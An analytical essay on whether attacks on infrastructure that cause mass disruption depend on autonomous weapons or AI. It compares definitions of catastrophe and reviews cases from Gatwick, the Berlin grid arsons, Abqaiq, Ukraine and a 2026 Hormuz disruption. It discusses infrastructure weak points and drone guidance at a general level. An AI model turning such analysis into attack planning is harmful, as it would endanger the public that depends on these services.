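# Do Attacks That Cause Mass Disruption Need Autonomous Weapons or AI?

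## What counts as mass disruption, as catastrophe and as autonomy?

An attack causes mass disruption when it deprives at least tens of thousands of people of services, movement or trade, but stays below the scale of a global catastrophe. Saboteurs can do this by damaging power lines, armed groups can fire on ships and airports, and hackers can shut down the computers that hospitals and factories run on. These methods all predate today's AI. But armies can now buy drones that find their own targets, and AI models can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm to people across the world, have therefore asked whether attacks on infrastructure depend on these technologies and how much worse the technologies could make them.

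Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) briefly consider autonomous weapons aimed at critical infrastructure in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a book chapter mostly about drone swarms and nuclear weapons. They note that non-state groups in the Yemen conflict have already used drones against oil pipelines and airports. They add that the world relies on "pinch points", narrow places or single facilities on which much of its trade, energy or data depends. Damage at one of them could spread far beyond the site, or could leave the world less able to respond to another catastrophe already under way.

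The paper concludes in a single sentence that such attacks "do not seem to necessarily require autonomous weapons", that they could produce widespread chaos, and that it is unclear whether they could grow into a global catastrophe. It works through no case in detail and estimates no damage, so this conclusion is best read as a considered guess that still needs testing.

The report's question contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. To test whether an attack requires autonomy, we can look for people who managed something comparable without it. The amount of disruption depends on how many people lost power or trade, for how long and at what cost, regardless of whether a person or a machine chose the target. Whether the harm could amount to a global catastrophe depends on how far it spreads and where one draws the line. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle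 the others. An attack might be impossible without autonomy but disrupt only one district, and people might wreck a world market without using any autonomy.

### Where disruption ends and catastrophe begins

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) set an early and much-used threshold in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, even if some region escapes unharmed. An event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, does not count. They deliberately leave the thousandfold gap between those points vague. That did little harm in their book, but it is awkward for attacks on infrastructure, because a very large one could well fall inside the gap.

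Maas and colleagues wanted a firmer line because weapons produce borderline cases. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They describe this threshold as the middle of Bostrom and Cirkovic's range, though in powers of ten it is nearer the top. Their definition doesn't count financial losses, so it would exclude an attack that destroyed 20 trillion dollars of trade and killed few people, while Bostrom and Cirkovic would include it. The definition also uses the word "fatalities", whereas the sentence about infrastructure refers to over one million "casualties", which usually includes the wounded. The definition is worded more carefully, so one million deaths is the fairer reading of their claim.

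*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar. Its 272 participants judged 24 kinds of risk from AI in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. "Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The threshold for deaths is close to that of Maas and colleagues, but the threshold for financial loss is one hundredth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

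Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% by 2030 if no one adds new safeguards. A loss of 100 billion dollars would count as catastrophic, and the category also includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that participants may have had different harms in mind, and that the levels for different harms may not be equivalent. They also compare their figures with forecasting tournament estimates, which ran from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. One tournament definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths. That stricter definition accounts for some of the gap, but these numbers don't show how much.

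Legislators have drawn the line lower still. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a "frontier model", one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the model must do one of the following:

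- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clause on cyberattacks makes autonomy part of the definition. This suits a law about AI developers, but the law can't be used here to test whether catastrophic cyberattacks need autonomy, because the answer would be yes by definition.

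| Source | Deaths | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million | 10 trillion dollars of loss | Global scale; vague below these figures |
| Maas and colleagues | 1 million | None | Several world regions, within several years |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than 100 billion dollars of loss | Civilisation-scale intangible harm also counts |
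| State of California | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than 1 billion dollars of property damage | One incident, with a frontier model in a listed role |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated floods, or cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, as national-level events once direct losses passed 100 million dollars. That is a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's sum, and a fair marker for the lower end of mass disruption. At the other extreme, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts "severe disruption to the social and political global order" as catastrophic. By that definition, disruption can become a catastrophe whatever the death toll, and because no figure is given, two people can disagree about whether it has and be unable to settle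 the question.

Much depends on which definition is used. Suppose saboteurs cut off electricity and fuel across three neighbouring countries for ten weeks. Forty thousand people die, most of them because hospitals, heating and clean water supplies fail. The economic loss is 600 billion dollars, including 30 billion in property damage.

This is not a global catastrophe by the definition of Maas and colleagues, which would require 25 times as many deaths, spread over more of the world. It belongs in the top class on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, because the loss is six times what that class requires. Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition doesn't settle the case, because both figures fall between the levels it excludes and those it includes. The numbers are far above the limits in the Californian law, but whether that law's definition applies depends on who or what did the damage. It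 applies if a frontier model did it through an unsupervised cyberattack, but not if people planned and carried out the sabotage by hand.

So a claim that an attack "could be catastrophic" is unclear until its author names a threshold. It is fairest to judge Maas and colleagues' claim by their own threshold of one million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 trillion dollars is a useful second measure, because an attack on trade may kill few people and still do enormous harm.

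### From preset weapons to AI agents

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and the most widely discussed definition comes from those talks. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the working draft of a UN group of government experts, covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in at any of those stages. A system counts even if it damages objects without killing anyone, which matters for attacks on infrastructure, and even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. In a 2026 session that the United Nations transcribed, the group went through a later version of this point, under which a system remains within the definition if people name only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in it to strike. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that promotes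 the laws of war, called the later version "workable and principled". The definition is not law, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva that November agreed only to continue the work for two more years.

Attacks vary in how much people decide before or during the attack and how much they leave to the machine. The definition covers one end of that range.

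A preset weapon, such as a missile with map coordinates, goes to a place or along a route that people fixed before launch. If the target has moved away, the missile hits whatever is there now. A piloted drone needs a person to steer it over a radio or cable link, and if the link fails, the attack usually fails too. Terminal guidance reduces that weakness by having software steer the drone through the last stretch to a target that a person picked. With a self-targeting drone, people supply a target description and an area to search, and the drone finds and selects the object it strikes. A swarm is several drones that adjust to one another to achieve a shared objective. It may choose its own targets, or it may fly in formation towards a target that a commander chose.

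The preset missile is automated. It carries out steps that people set beforehand, and however refined its navigation may be, people decided what it would hit. A system is autonomous when it chooses targets or actions during the attack and no person approves each choice. By this rule, a drone using terminal guidance is not autonomous if it stays with the object its operator picked. But if it loses that object in the last few seconds of flight and locks on to a similar vehicle nearby without a person's approval, it has selected a target and is acting autonomously.

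An attack can involve AI without autonomy, or the reverse, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. Maas and colleagues describe the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 with a remotely controlled machine gun. A person chose the target and fired from over 1,000 miles away, and AI reportedly corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half between the operator and the gun. Dozens of navies, meanwhile, have for years protected their ships with cannons that detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own. A 2017 survey that the chapter cites found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator, and most of these predate the current wave of AI.

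Software attacks cover a similar range. In a manual intrusion, a person breaks into a network and decides on each step. A program can also perform a fixed series of operations at a set hour, which is the same kind of automation as the preset missile. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without further human action. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. It can check the result of each action and change its plan, and may choose a target or method that nobody mentioned to it.

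Worms are hard to classify. A typical worm follows steps as fixed as those of any other program, but no person picks its victims; it spreads to whatever computers it can reach and infect. If a weapon that selects objects within a category is autonomous, then by the same reasoning a worm is autonomous in its choice of targets, though not in its choice of actions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) sorts past cases in roughly this way. It counts two 2017 worms, NotPetya and WannaCry, as autonomous cyber weapons and excludes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because human operators directed it.

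Their list is looser than their definition, though. The definition requires a system to choose both its own targets and its own actions, and a worm that follows fixed steps may not do the second. The list also includes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept hidden access to American infrastructure for at least five years, but that does not show that software, rather than people, chose where to go. It is safer to conclude that worms, which long predate AI agents, provide evidence about software that chooses its own targets but very little about software that also decides what to do.

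### What "needed" can mean

Maas and colleagues write that attacks on infrastructure do not seem to require autonomy. This most naturally means that autonomy is not strictly necessary, and that enough people, with enough effort, could carry out an attack of the same kind and size without it. One real counterexample is enough to refute a claim of strict necessity.

Autonomy might still be necessary for a particular attacker. A group of six people may need it to carry out an attack that a state with thousands of trained drone pilots could carry out manually. Judging this requires knowing the attacker's staff, skills and money, and something about the defences. A weaker claim is that the attacker could manage without autonomy but gets a larger or cheaper attack by using it. Only a comparison of the attack's size or cost with and without autonomy can settle that claim.

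These meanings are easy to confuse. People harvested wheat by hand for thousands of years, so nobody strictly needs a combine harvester to do it, but two farmers with a thousand hectares can't manage without one. Similarly, proof that an army once blacked out a city with preset missiles would show that autonomy isn't strictly necessary, but would leave open what it might do for a small group with a modest budget.

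The same test works for all three meanings. The test is to replace the autonomous part of the attack with people or preset instructions, keep the target, the defences and the other equipment the same, and see what the attack can still do. The replacement may use as many people as anyone could assemble when testing for strict necessity, but only the people a particular attacker has when testing whether that attacker needs autonomy. If the attack is still possible either way, autonomy contributed the difference in size and cost.

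If 200 self-targeting drones could set fire to a country's fuel depots, drones with preset coordinates could do nearly as much damage, because depots do not move. Preset coordinates would not work against fuel lorries on the road, but a large army could use 200 pilots instead. A group with ten pilots would have to fly the drones a few at a time, and most drivers would leave the road after the first strikes. Autonomy is not strictly necessary for this attack, but without it the smaller group would burn only a handful of lorries instead of causing a national fuel shortage. Under strong jamming, even a large army could not replace the software with pilots who depend on radio. People could also replace a computer worm by breaking into computers one by one. They might eventually reach the same machines, but defenders would have far longer to notice and respond.

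The test concerns an attack that did not take place, so the best evidence is usually a real attack of similar size that people carried out without autonomy. Applying the test also requires knowing which part of an attack was autonomous, and the public record often doesn't show this. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya fully autonomously. Maas and colleagues found it difficult to establish whether drones in Ukraine that can attack fully autonomously had been used that way.

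## How much disruption have physical attacks caused without autonomy?

Attacks without autonomous tools have shut airports, left a city district without heating in January, halved a country's oil output and cut power to millions of homes. These are the real cases to use as comparisons in the replacement test. The attackers ranged from one or two people with ordinary drones to a state that launched hundreds of weapons in a night.

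### Airports that closed because of a sighting

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen airport stopped all flights for nearly four hours after reports of large drones nearby, disrupting travel for about 20,000 passengers. Oslo's airport closed for about three hours the same night. Munich's airport closed on two successive evenings in early October, and nearly 10,000 people missed flights or had to wait for them. By the end of the year, Danish police had not named an operator.

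An earlier closure at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, lasted much longer. Drone sightings began on 19 December 2018, and the airport suspended flights for 30 hours. According to the BBC's *Gatwick Airport drone attack*, this disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police received 129 reports of drone activity, 109 of them from witnesses they thought credible, and came to believe that two drones were involved. They ruled out 96 people and charged no one.

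The police operation cost £790,000. *Gatwick's December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million* (Detrick, 2019) reports an estimate that airlines lost about £50 million, or about £350 per passenger. The estimate is rough because the newspaper that made it scaled up from one airline, easyJet, which had announced a loss of £15 million.

Most of this harm came from caution. Witnesses described 12 spells of drone activity over three days, each lasting between seven and 45 minutes. Even if every spell had lasted 45 minutes, the total would be nine hours, less than a third of the closure. The runway stayed shut the rest of the time because nobody could be sure the drones had gone, and a collision could bring down an airliner. In AirlineRatings' *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*, the local police chief accepts that some reports may have been of police drones searching for the intruder,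 but is "absolutely certain" that a drone was flying while the airport was closed.

This disruption didn't require autonomy, because people can steer ordinary drones near a runway, with one operator for each drone. Autonomous drones might not have needed a radio link that police could trace, but police didn't find the operators anyway.

### Two fires in Berlin

Early on 9 September 2025, arsonists set fire to power lines in south-east Berlin, cutting electricity to about 50,000 households and businesses. The city's grid operator needed around 60 hours to reconnect the last of them, using an interim link between two lines (Stromnetz Berlin, *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025). *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that the damage is estimated at up to 70 million euros and that investigators suspect four people aged 28 to 36 from the far-left scene.

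A second fire, on 3 January 2026, caused Berlin's longest outage since 1945. It cut off about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026). OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis from a research institute in Warsaw, reports that about 100,000 people were affected and 74 care homes lost power. A far-left group that calls itself Vulkangruppe, or "volcano group", claimed the attack. Nobody has published the number of people who took part.

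The power cut also left many homes without heating in freezing weather, and seven of the area's nine pharmacies could not open on the Monday. Volksstimme's *Nach Stromausfall* reports that more than 13,000 people worked on the response, including 7,851 police officers. The total cost is unknown because nobody has to report such losses to the city government, as it explains in a parliamentary paper, Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Lehren aus dem Blackout in Berlin (5)* (2026). The city government received about 2,800 claims worth roughly 1.03 million euros, mostly from residents who had paid to sleep somewhere else.

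The head of Stromnetz Berlin told state politicians that the grid's planning rules had dealt with technical faults but not attacks, according to taz's *Aufarbeitung des Stromausfalls*. A single fire could therefore disable both a supply and its backup. Repair took far longer than the attack. The work was complicated because crews had to join cables made of different materials in the cold, according to Volksstimme's *Stromversorgung im Berliner Südwesten ist angelaufen*. They reconnected about half of the households over the first four days and the rest on the fifth, using a temporary line. The operator expected to need until the end of 2026 to put the original cables back.

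Similar attacks have caused much less disruption. In October 2026 arsonists set fire to power cables in another part of Berlin, and 19 businesses lost electricity for 106 minutes, until the operator started a mobile generator. The city government gives these figures in its answers in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksextremistischer Brandanschlag auf die Stromversorgung in der Nacht zum 5. Oktober 2026* (2026). The January fire cut off about 2,500 times as many customers. So the scale of the disruption depends heavily on where the attack happens and what spare supply the operator has, and the January outage is a poor guide to how much disruption such attacks usually cause.

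The replacement test is easy to apply to arson, because people carried out the attacks entirely by hand. A small group can cause mass disruption for several days without any drone or computer.

### Nineteen people and four airliners

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field after its passengers fought back. The attacks killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. The US commission that investigated the attacks estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the city's losses through June 2002 at $33 billion to $36 billion, counting earnings, property and the clean-up, which is at least 66,000 times the estimated cost of the plot.

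Much of the disruption again came from the reaction to the attacks. The US government grounded civil aviation for about two days, and the New York Stock Exchange stayed closed until 17 September. Passenger numbers on US airlines did not return to their earlier level until July 2004. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks because people were afraid to fly and drove instead.

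The September 11 hijackers steered the planes to their targets, as a guidance system steers a missile, so an attack that cost tens of billions of dollars didn't require autonomy. But al-Qaeda had men who could fly an airliner and were willing to die doing it, and few groups can recruit such people. A group without them might need machine guidance to hit a distant building, although a machine that follows preset coordinates would be enough.

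The attack also relied on surprise. Crews and passengers in 2001 expected hijackers to land and negotiate, and airlines have since fitted reinforced cockpit doors. The attack is therefore weaker evidence of what 19 people could do now than of what they could do against the defences of 2001.

### Why preset weapons are enough against buildings

On 14 September 2019, attackers launched 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, by the Saudi defence ministry's count, at a Saudi oilfield and at Abqaiq, a plant that prepares much of the country's crude oil for export. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, but the American, Saudi and several European governments blamed Iran. The attack killed nobody but stopped the production of 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi output and 5% of the world's supply.

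When trading reopened, the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, jumped by almost 20% and ended the day up about 15%. At the earlier price of roughly $60 a barrel, the lost output was worth around $340 million a day. Saudi Arabia kept most of its exports going from storage and restored output within about two weeks. By the end of the month, the price had almost returned to its earlier level.

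Public accounts give no sign that any of the 25 weapons chose its own target, and none needed to. Before launching a preset attack drone, people enter the coordinates of the target and of points along the way. The drone calculates its position from satellite signals. If those signals fail, it can estimate how far it has travelled using sensors that measure its turns and changes of speed. An autopilot compares the drone's position with the planned route, corrects its course, and steers it into the target.

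The drone never has to recognise anything. Oil plants and fuel depots do not move, so software that can tell a storage tank from a lorry adds little.

A drone with preset guidance may miss by a wide margin after a long flight without satellite signals, because its estimate of its position drifts. It will also hit a tank even if the owners emptied it the day before. Terminal guidance or self-targeting could help with both problems, and so may improve accuracy even against buildings. At Abqaiq, though, preset weapons were accurate enough to stop half of a major exporter's production.

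A large preset attack doesn't need many pilots either. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025), a commentary, points out that programmed routes let one operator direct dozens of drones, and says that Islamic State and Hezbollah are reportedly already using this feature. This is automation, although the commentary presents it as autonomy. If the targets don't move, automation can provide much of the reduction in staff that people expect from autonomous drones.

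### Ukraine's electricity

Russia began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022 and has continued it across the country for years. By mid-November 2022, more than 10 million people were without power at one time, according to President Zelensky. Hackers had briefly cut electricity in parts of Ukraine years earlier, but never on this scale.

The strikes were still causing severe hardship in the winter of 2026. On 9 January, one left about 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv, half the city's total, without heating in hard frost, and the mayor advised residents to leave for a while if they could. Engineers reconnected most of them, but on 20 January another strike cut off heating to more than 5,000 blocks, most of which had only just got it back. In February 2025, the World Bank and its partners had already estimated that rebuilding Ukraine's energy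 and mining industries would cost almost $68 billion over ten years.

Most of the drones in this campaign have been Shaheds, an Iranian design that normally flies to preset coordinates. *A Plague on the Horizon* (Kallenborn, 2024) notes that Ukraine shot them down at high rates, but the attacks still hurt it because it had to protect power stations and cities with air defences that its troops needed at the front. If the defender uses an expensive missile against each cheap drone, it also has fewer missiles left to use against aircraft.

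The later strikes are weaker evidence than the first ones of what attacks can do without autonomy, because by 2025 Russia was fitting some of its drones with cameras, radio links or guidance software. Outsiders can't say how much of the damage in January 2026 those drones did. Such equipment was rare in the first winter, when 10 million people lost power. If Russia had replaced every newer drone with a preset one, the 2026 strikes would probably have been less accurate. They could still have caused a national blackout, because Russia had already caused one.

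| Attack | Attackers | Means | Reach | Main service back after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen airport, 2025 | Unknown | Reported drones | About 20,000 passengers | 4 hours | No figure |
| Gatwick airport, 2018 | Unknown | Probably two drones | 140,000 passengers | 30 hours | About £50 million to airlines |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Four suspects | Arson | 50,000 households and businesses | 60 hours | Up to 70 million euros |
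| Berlin, January 2026 | Unknown | Arson | About 100,000 people | 100 hours | No official total |
| September 11, 2001 | 19 hijackers | Four airliners | All US civil flights | 2 days | 33 to 36 billion dollars in New York |
| Abqaiq, 2019 | Disputed; several governments blamed Iran | 25 drones and missiles | 5% of world oil supply | About 2 weeks | About 340 million dollars of oil a day |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Russian armed forces | Thousands of missiles and drones | More than 10 million people at once | Hours to weeks, until the next strike | 68 billion dollars to rebuild energy and mining |

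### What kept the damage down

None of these attacks comes close to a global catastrophe. September 11 caused about 0.3% of the one million deaths in Maas and colleagues' definition. It would take more than 100,000 fires as costly as the one in Berlin in September 2025 to reach the 10 trillion dollars in losses in Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. All the oil production lost at Abqaiq would have had to stay off the market for about 80 years for its value to reach that sum. This arithmetic is crude, since a long shortage does more harm per day than a short one, but the gaps are very wide.

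Geography explains part of this. The Berlin fires cut power to only a few districts, so people elsewhere in the city could take in relatives or bring supplies. Even the strikes on Ukraine left neighbouring countries' grids working, so Ukraine could import power from them. The attack on Abqaiq raised oil prices worldwide, but only until Saudi engineers repaired the plant. When ships dare not use a sea route, however, as with the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, engineers may have nothing to repair.

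Repair explains more, because an outage lasts only if attackers break equipment faster than engineers can fix or bypass it. In Berlin, the two large fires were almost four months apart, and the operator restored supply less than five days after each. Russia has been able to attack again within days or weeks, and in September 2025 it launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single night.

That takes factories, trained crews and a supply chain. Kallenborn writes that an army may be able to build 10,000 drones that work together in battle, but it must also deliver them and replace the ones it loses. He cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Preset drones must also be delivered and replaced, and no small group has anything like the capacity to do this. Better software wouldn't provide that capacity, although drones that hit their targets more often would reduce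 the number needed.

### Why small groups rarely try

Such attacks are uncommon, even though a few people can cut off power to 100,000 others. Volksstimme reports that security agencies count twelve arson attacks on public infrastructure in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg since 2011 that were claimed under the name "Vulkangruppen". That is fewer than one a year, and most of them disrupted far less than the fire of January 2026. Berlin's domestic intelligence service counts 650 people in the city as violence-oriented left-wing extremists, according to the government's answers to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. Other groups have also set fires, so the twelve are not a full count, but very few of those 650 people can be attacking the grid in any given year.

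Motive is one reason. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists mostly wanted a large audience rather than many deaths. A power cut gets attention, but it has no single dramatic scene, and it often hurts the people the attackers hope to win over. The letter claiming responsibility for the October 2026 fire named three technology firms as the targets and accused them of making products with military uses. The loss of heating in 74 care homes is hard to present as a blow against those firms. The political scientist Max Abrahms argued in 2008 that many people join terrorist groups mainly for companionship. If so, they may have little interest in working out how to do the most economic damage.

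Skill matters as well. Michael Kenney, who studies how terrorist groups learn, argued in 2010 that written instructions are a poor substitute for practice, and that practice is hard to get in secret. OSW saw "a high level of professionalism" in the January attack on Berlin. A series of attacks on the electricity network in three German states over about a week was less effective. Police arrested a suspect in September 2026, and prosecutors believe he was trying to cause widespread blackouts, as wallstreet-online's *Verdächtiger vor BGH-Richter* (2026) reports. Several units at one power station stopped for days, but no customers lost electricity, according to ABP Live's *German Police Arrest 48-Year-Old Suspect Over Series Of Power Grid Attacks*. Grid operators normally keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large generator, so disabling one often doesn't affect the public.

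The third reason is the risk of getting caught. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reports that officials at first could not rule out a foreign power in the September 2026 attacks, because the government had just blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack at Leipzig/Halle Airport. Within about a week, they had traced the sabotage to one man and arrested him. The Strategist lists other things that can make a plot fail, including traces left at the scene, accomplices who lose their nerve or inform on the others, and difficulty getting explosives.

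Detection can't fully explain why such attacks are rare. The Berlin arsonists needed no explosives, and investigators had detained no one when OSW wrote in January 2026. Six months after the September 2025 fire, they searched 17 homes and other premises, and the four suspects were still contesting the seizure of their devices in July, according to Mandurino. Attacks remained rare even when they took only ordinary means and offered a fair chance of escape, which suggests that a lack of willing attackers limits them more than a lack of tools. The evidence is thin because it comes largely from one city, and nobody outside the security services knows how many plots police stopped early.

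The Strategist article predicts that autonomous drones will remove several of these obstacles, because a machine doesn't panic or talk to the police, and its owner can be far away when it strikes. That could matter a good deal to a group that already wants to attack the grid but lacks the nerve or the people. But a preset drone also lets its owner stay far away, and it can't talk to the police either. Neither kind of drone gives a group a reason to attack a power line.

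## What did the 2026 disruption of the Strait of Hormuz show?

A state under attack may have a stronger reason to cut off trade than most groups have to black out a city. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran controlled one shore of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Within three days, hardly any tankers were using the strait. This caused the largest disruption of oil supply in history, which is so far the best evidence of what an attack on trade can do to the world economy.

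### Small events in crowded places

The strait is a chokepoint, or what Maas and colleagues call a "pinch point". *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) argued that a moderate eruption might cause a global catastrophe if it happened where shipping lanes, air routes and undersea cables converge. Researchers had mostly assumed that only the very largest eruptions could do so. A modest eruption in Iceland in 2010 closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger but cost about $740 million in 2021 dollars.

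They name seven such places, including Taiwan and the Strait of Malacca. Hormuz is not among them because the list covers only places that volcanoes threaten. The reasoning also applies to attackers, since a small attack can cause mass disruption if they choose the right place to strike.

The examples are far from a global catastrophe, though. The Icelandic eruption cost 5 billion dollars, and Bostrom and Cirkovic regard even 10 billion as clearly too little to count as one. A container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021 held up trade at an estimated cost of 6 to 10 billion dollars a week. The largest figure that Mani and colleagues cite, up to 7.63 trillion dollars of lost output over five years, comes from a model of a big eruption at Mount Rainier, near Seattle. The real closures lasted days or weeks, so we can learn little from them about a chokepoint that stays shut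 for months.

### From the first strikes to the December mines

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states. By 2 March, tanker traffic had nearly stopped after weapons hit at least three vessels. Bousso's *Oil markets' bet on a brief Iran shock* reported at the time that about 150 ships were stranded nearby, although nobody had formally closed the strait. That day Saudi Arabia shut its largest domestic refinery after a drone strike. Qatar stopped production at Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefying natural gas so that ships can carry it.

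Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the strait. The average for March, April and May was 2.7 million, according to the International Energy Agency's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The price of North Sea crude reached a record 144 dollars a barrel in early April.

Iran also did lasting damage on land. A missile strike on Ras Laffan on 19 March disabled about 3% of the world's capacity to liquefy gas. Connelly (2026), in *MENA Energy Recap, Q1-2026*, reports that the head of Qatar's state energy company expected repairs to take years, and that early estimates put lost revenue at $20 billion a year. By mid-April, attackers had targeted more than 60 energy sites around the Gulf and damaged about 50, at least eight of them severely, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Gulf Energy Disruption and the Fragility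 of Global Markets*.

The United States and Iran announced a truce on 7 April, but Argus (2026) reported that ships still could not use most of the strait. Peace talks failed the following weekend, and on 13 April the US began a naval blockade of its own (Axios, *Iran war "halted" global economic momentum and fueled inflation, IMF warns*, 2026). In June the two governments agreed to reopen the strait. Shipping was recovering by the start of July, after more than 100 days of disruption (Arab News, *Strait of Hormuz reopens*, 2026). The recovery was short. The US resumed its strikes, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July (Daily Sabah, *IMF says global growth weighed down by Iran war*, 2026).

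Since then, oil exports have continued despite attacks. Tankers shuttle through the strait at night in a lane that American forces protect, then transfer their cargo to other ships outside. With the help of pipelines, Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day in November, roughly 80% of the pre-war level, according to Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026). By then, 26 seafarers had died while working since the war began.

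In early December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that three tankers had struck mines in the strait, and later that mines had set two on fire. Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) adds that Brent crude rose to about $95 a barrel on 2 December. That was roughly 30% more than before the war.

### What kept the ships away

Iran used missiles, drones and mines, and nothing in public accounts suggests that any of them had to choose its own target. Weapons sent to preset coordinates can hit refineries and gas plants, as they did at Abqaiq in 2019. A moving tanker is harder to hit this way, but a person can steer a drone into it, or a missile can find it with its own radar at the end of its flight.

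Such missiles sometimes select their own targets by mistake. In 1982, Argentina fired two missiles at British warships near the Falkland Islands. One of the warships diverted them with decoys, and they hit a merchant ship, the *Atlantic Conveyor*. By the rule used for drones, those missiles acted autonomously. Similar errors may have happened in the Gulf, but the technology is old and doesn't depend on today's AI.

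Mines work without human control in one sense, because nobody approves each ship they damage. But the simplest kind explodes when any hull touches it, without selecting a target. Others have sensors that respond to a ship's magnetism or noise, which is closer to choosing within a category. Governments agreed on rules for contact mines in 1907, so even someone who counts mines as autonomous can't use them to show that closing a strait takes AI.

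Fear of attack disrupted shipping more than the damage itself did. In the first three days of the war, hits on a few vessels stopped nearly all tanker traffic. In October, the data company Lloyd's List Intelligence confirmed 37 attacks on vessels, the most in any month of the war, yet Naharnet reports that crude exports almost completely recovered that month. The amount of disruption therefore depends less on how many ships are hit than on whether owners, crews and insurers think the next voyage is worth the risk.

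A large tanker carries about two million barrels, worth 190 million dollars at December's price, and the owner may lose the ship as well. Insurers can raise the price of war cover or withdraw it at short notice. In March nobody knew how many ships Iran would hit, and there was no protected lane. By autumn, owners had months of experience to judge by and could charge much more for taking the risk. Freight to Asia reached 37 dollars a barrel, more than five times the pre-war rate, or 74 million dollars for a full cargo.

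Iran has also threatened shipowners without using weapons at the time. It is compiling a blacklist of ships that use the American lane instead of its own inspection procedure, and their owners risk fines or confiscation. The list now includes 26 tugs, which tow damaged tankers and fight fires on them. These threats work because Iran has already hit ships, including at least two tugs.

By the replacement test, Iran clearly did not need weapons that choose their own targets in March. Even if it used some, piloted drones, ordinary missiles or mines could have hit three ships instead. The answer is less certain for the autumn, when tankers crossed in the dark without broadcasting their positions, and weapons that could search for them might have hit more. The case shows little about what small groups could do, because Iran had a long coastline beside the strait, a large arsenal and the ability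 to keep attacking for nine months.

### Iranian attacks, the American blockade and the wider war

The blockade did not cause the initial collapse, because it began only in mid-April. *IMF sees global oil shortfall this year* (Ziady and Yang, 2026) reports that world oil supply had already fallen by 10.1 million barrels a day in March. The blockade's main effect came later, on Iran's own exports. At the start of the war, Iran had 136 million barrels stored outside the region, mostly on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, and it kept supplying China from there. By December that oil was gone. Naharnet reports that Iran's oil revenue could reach zero in mid-December.

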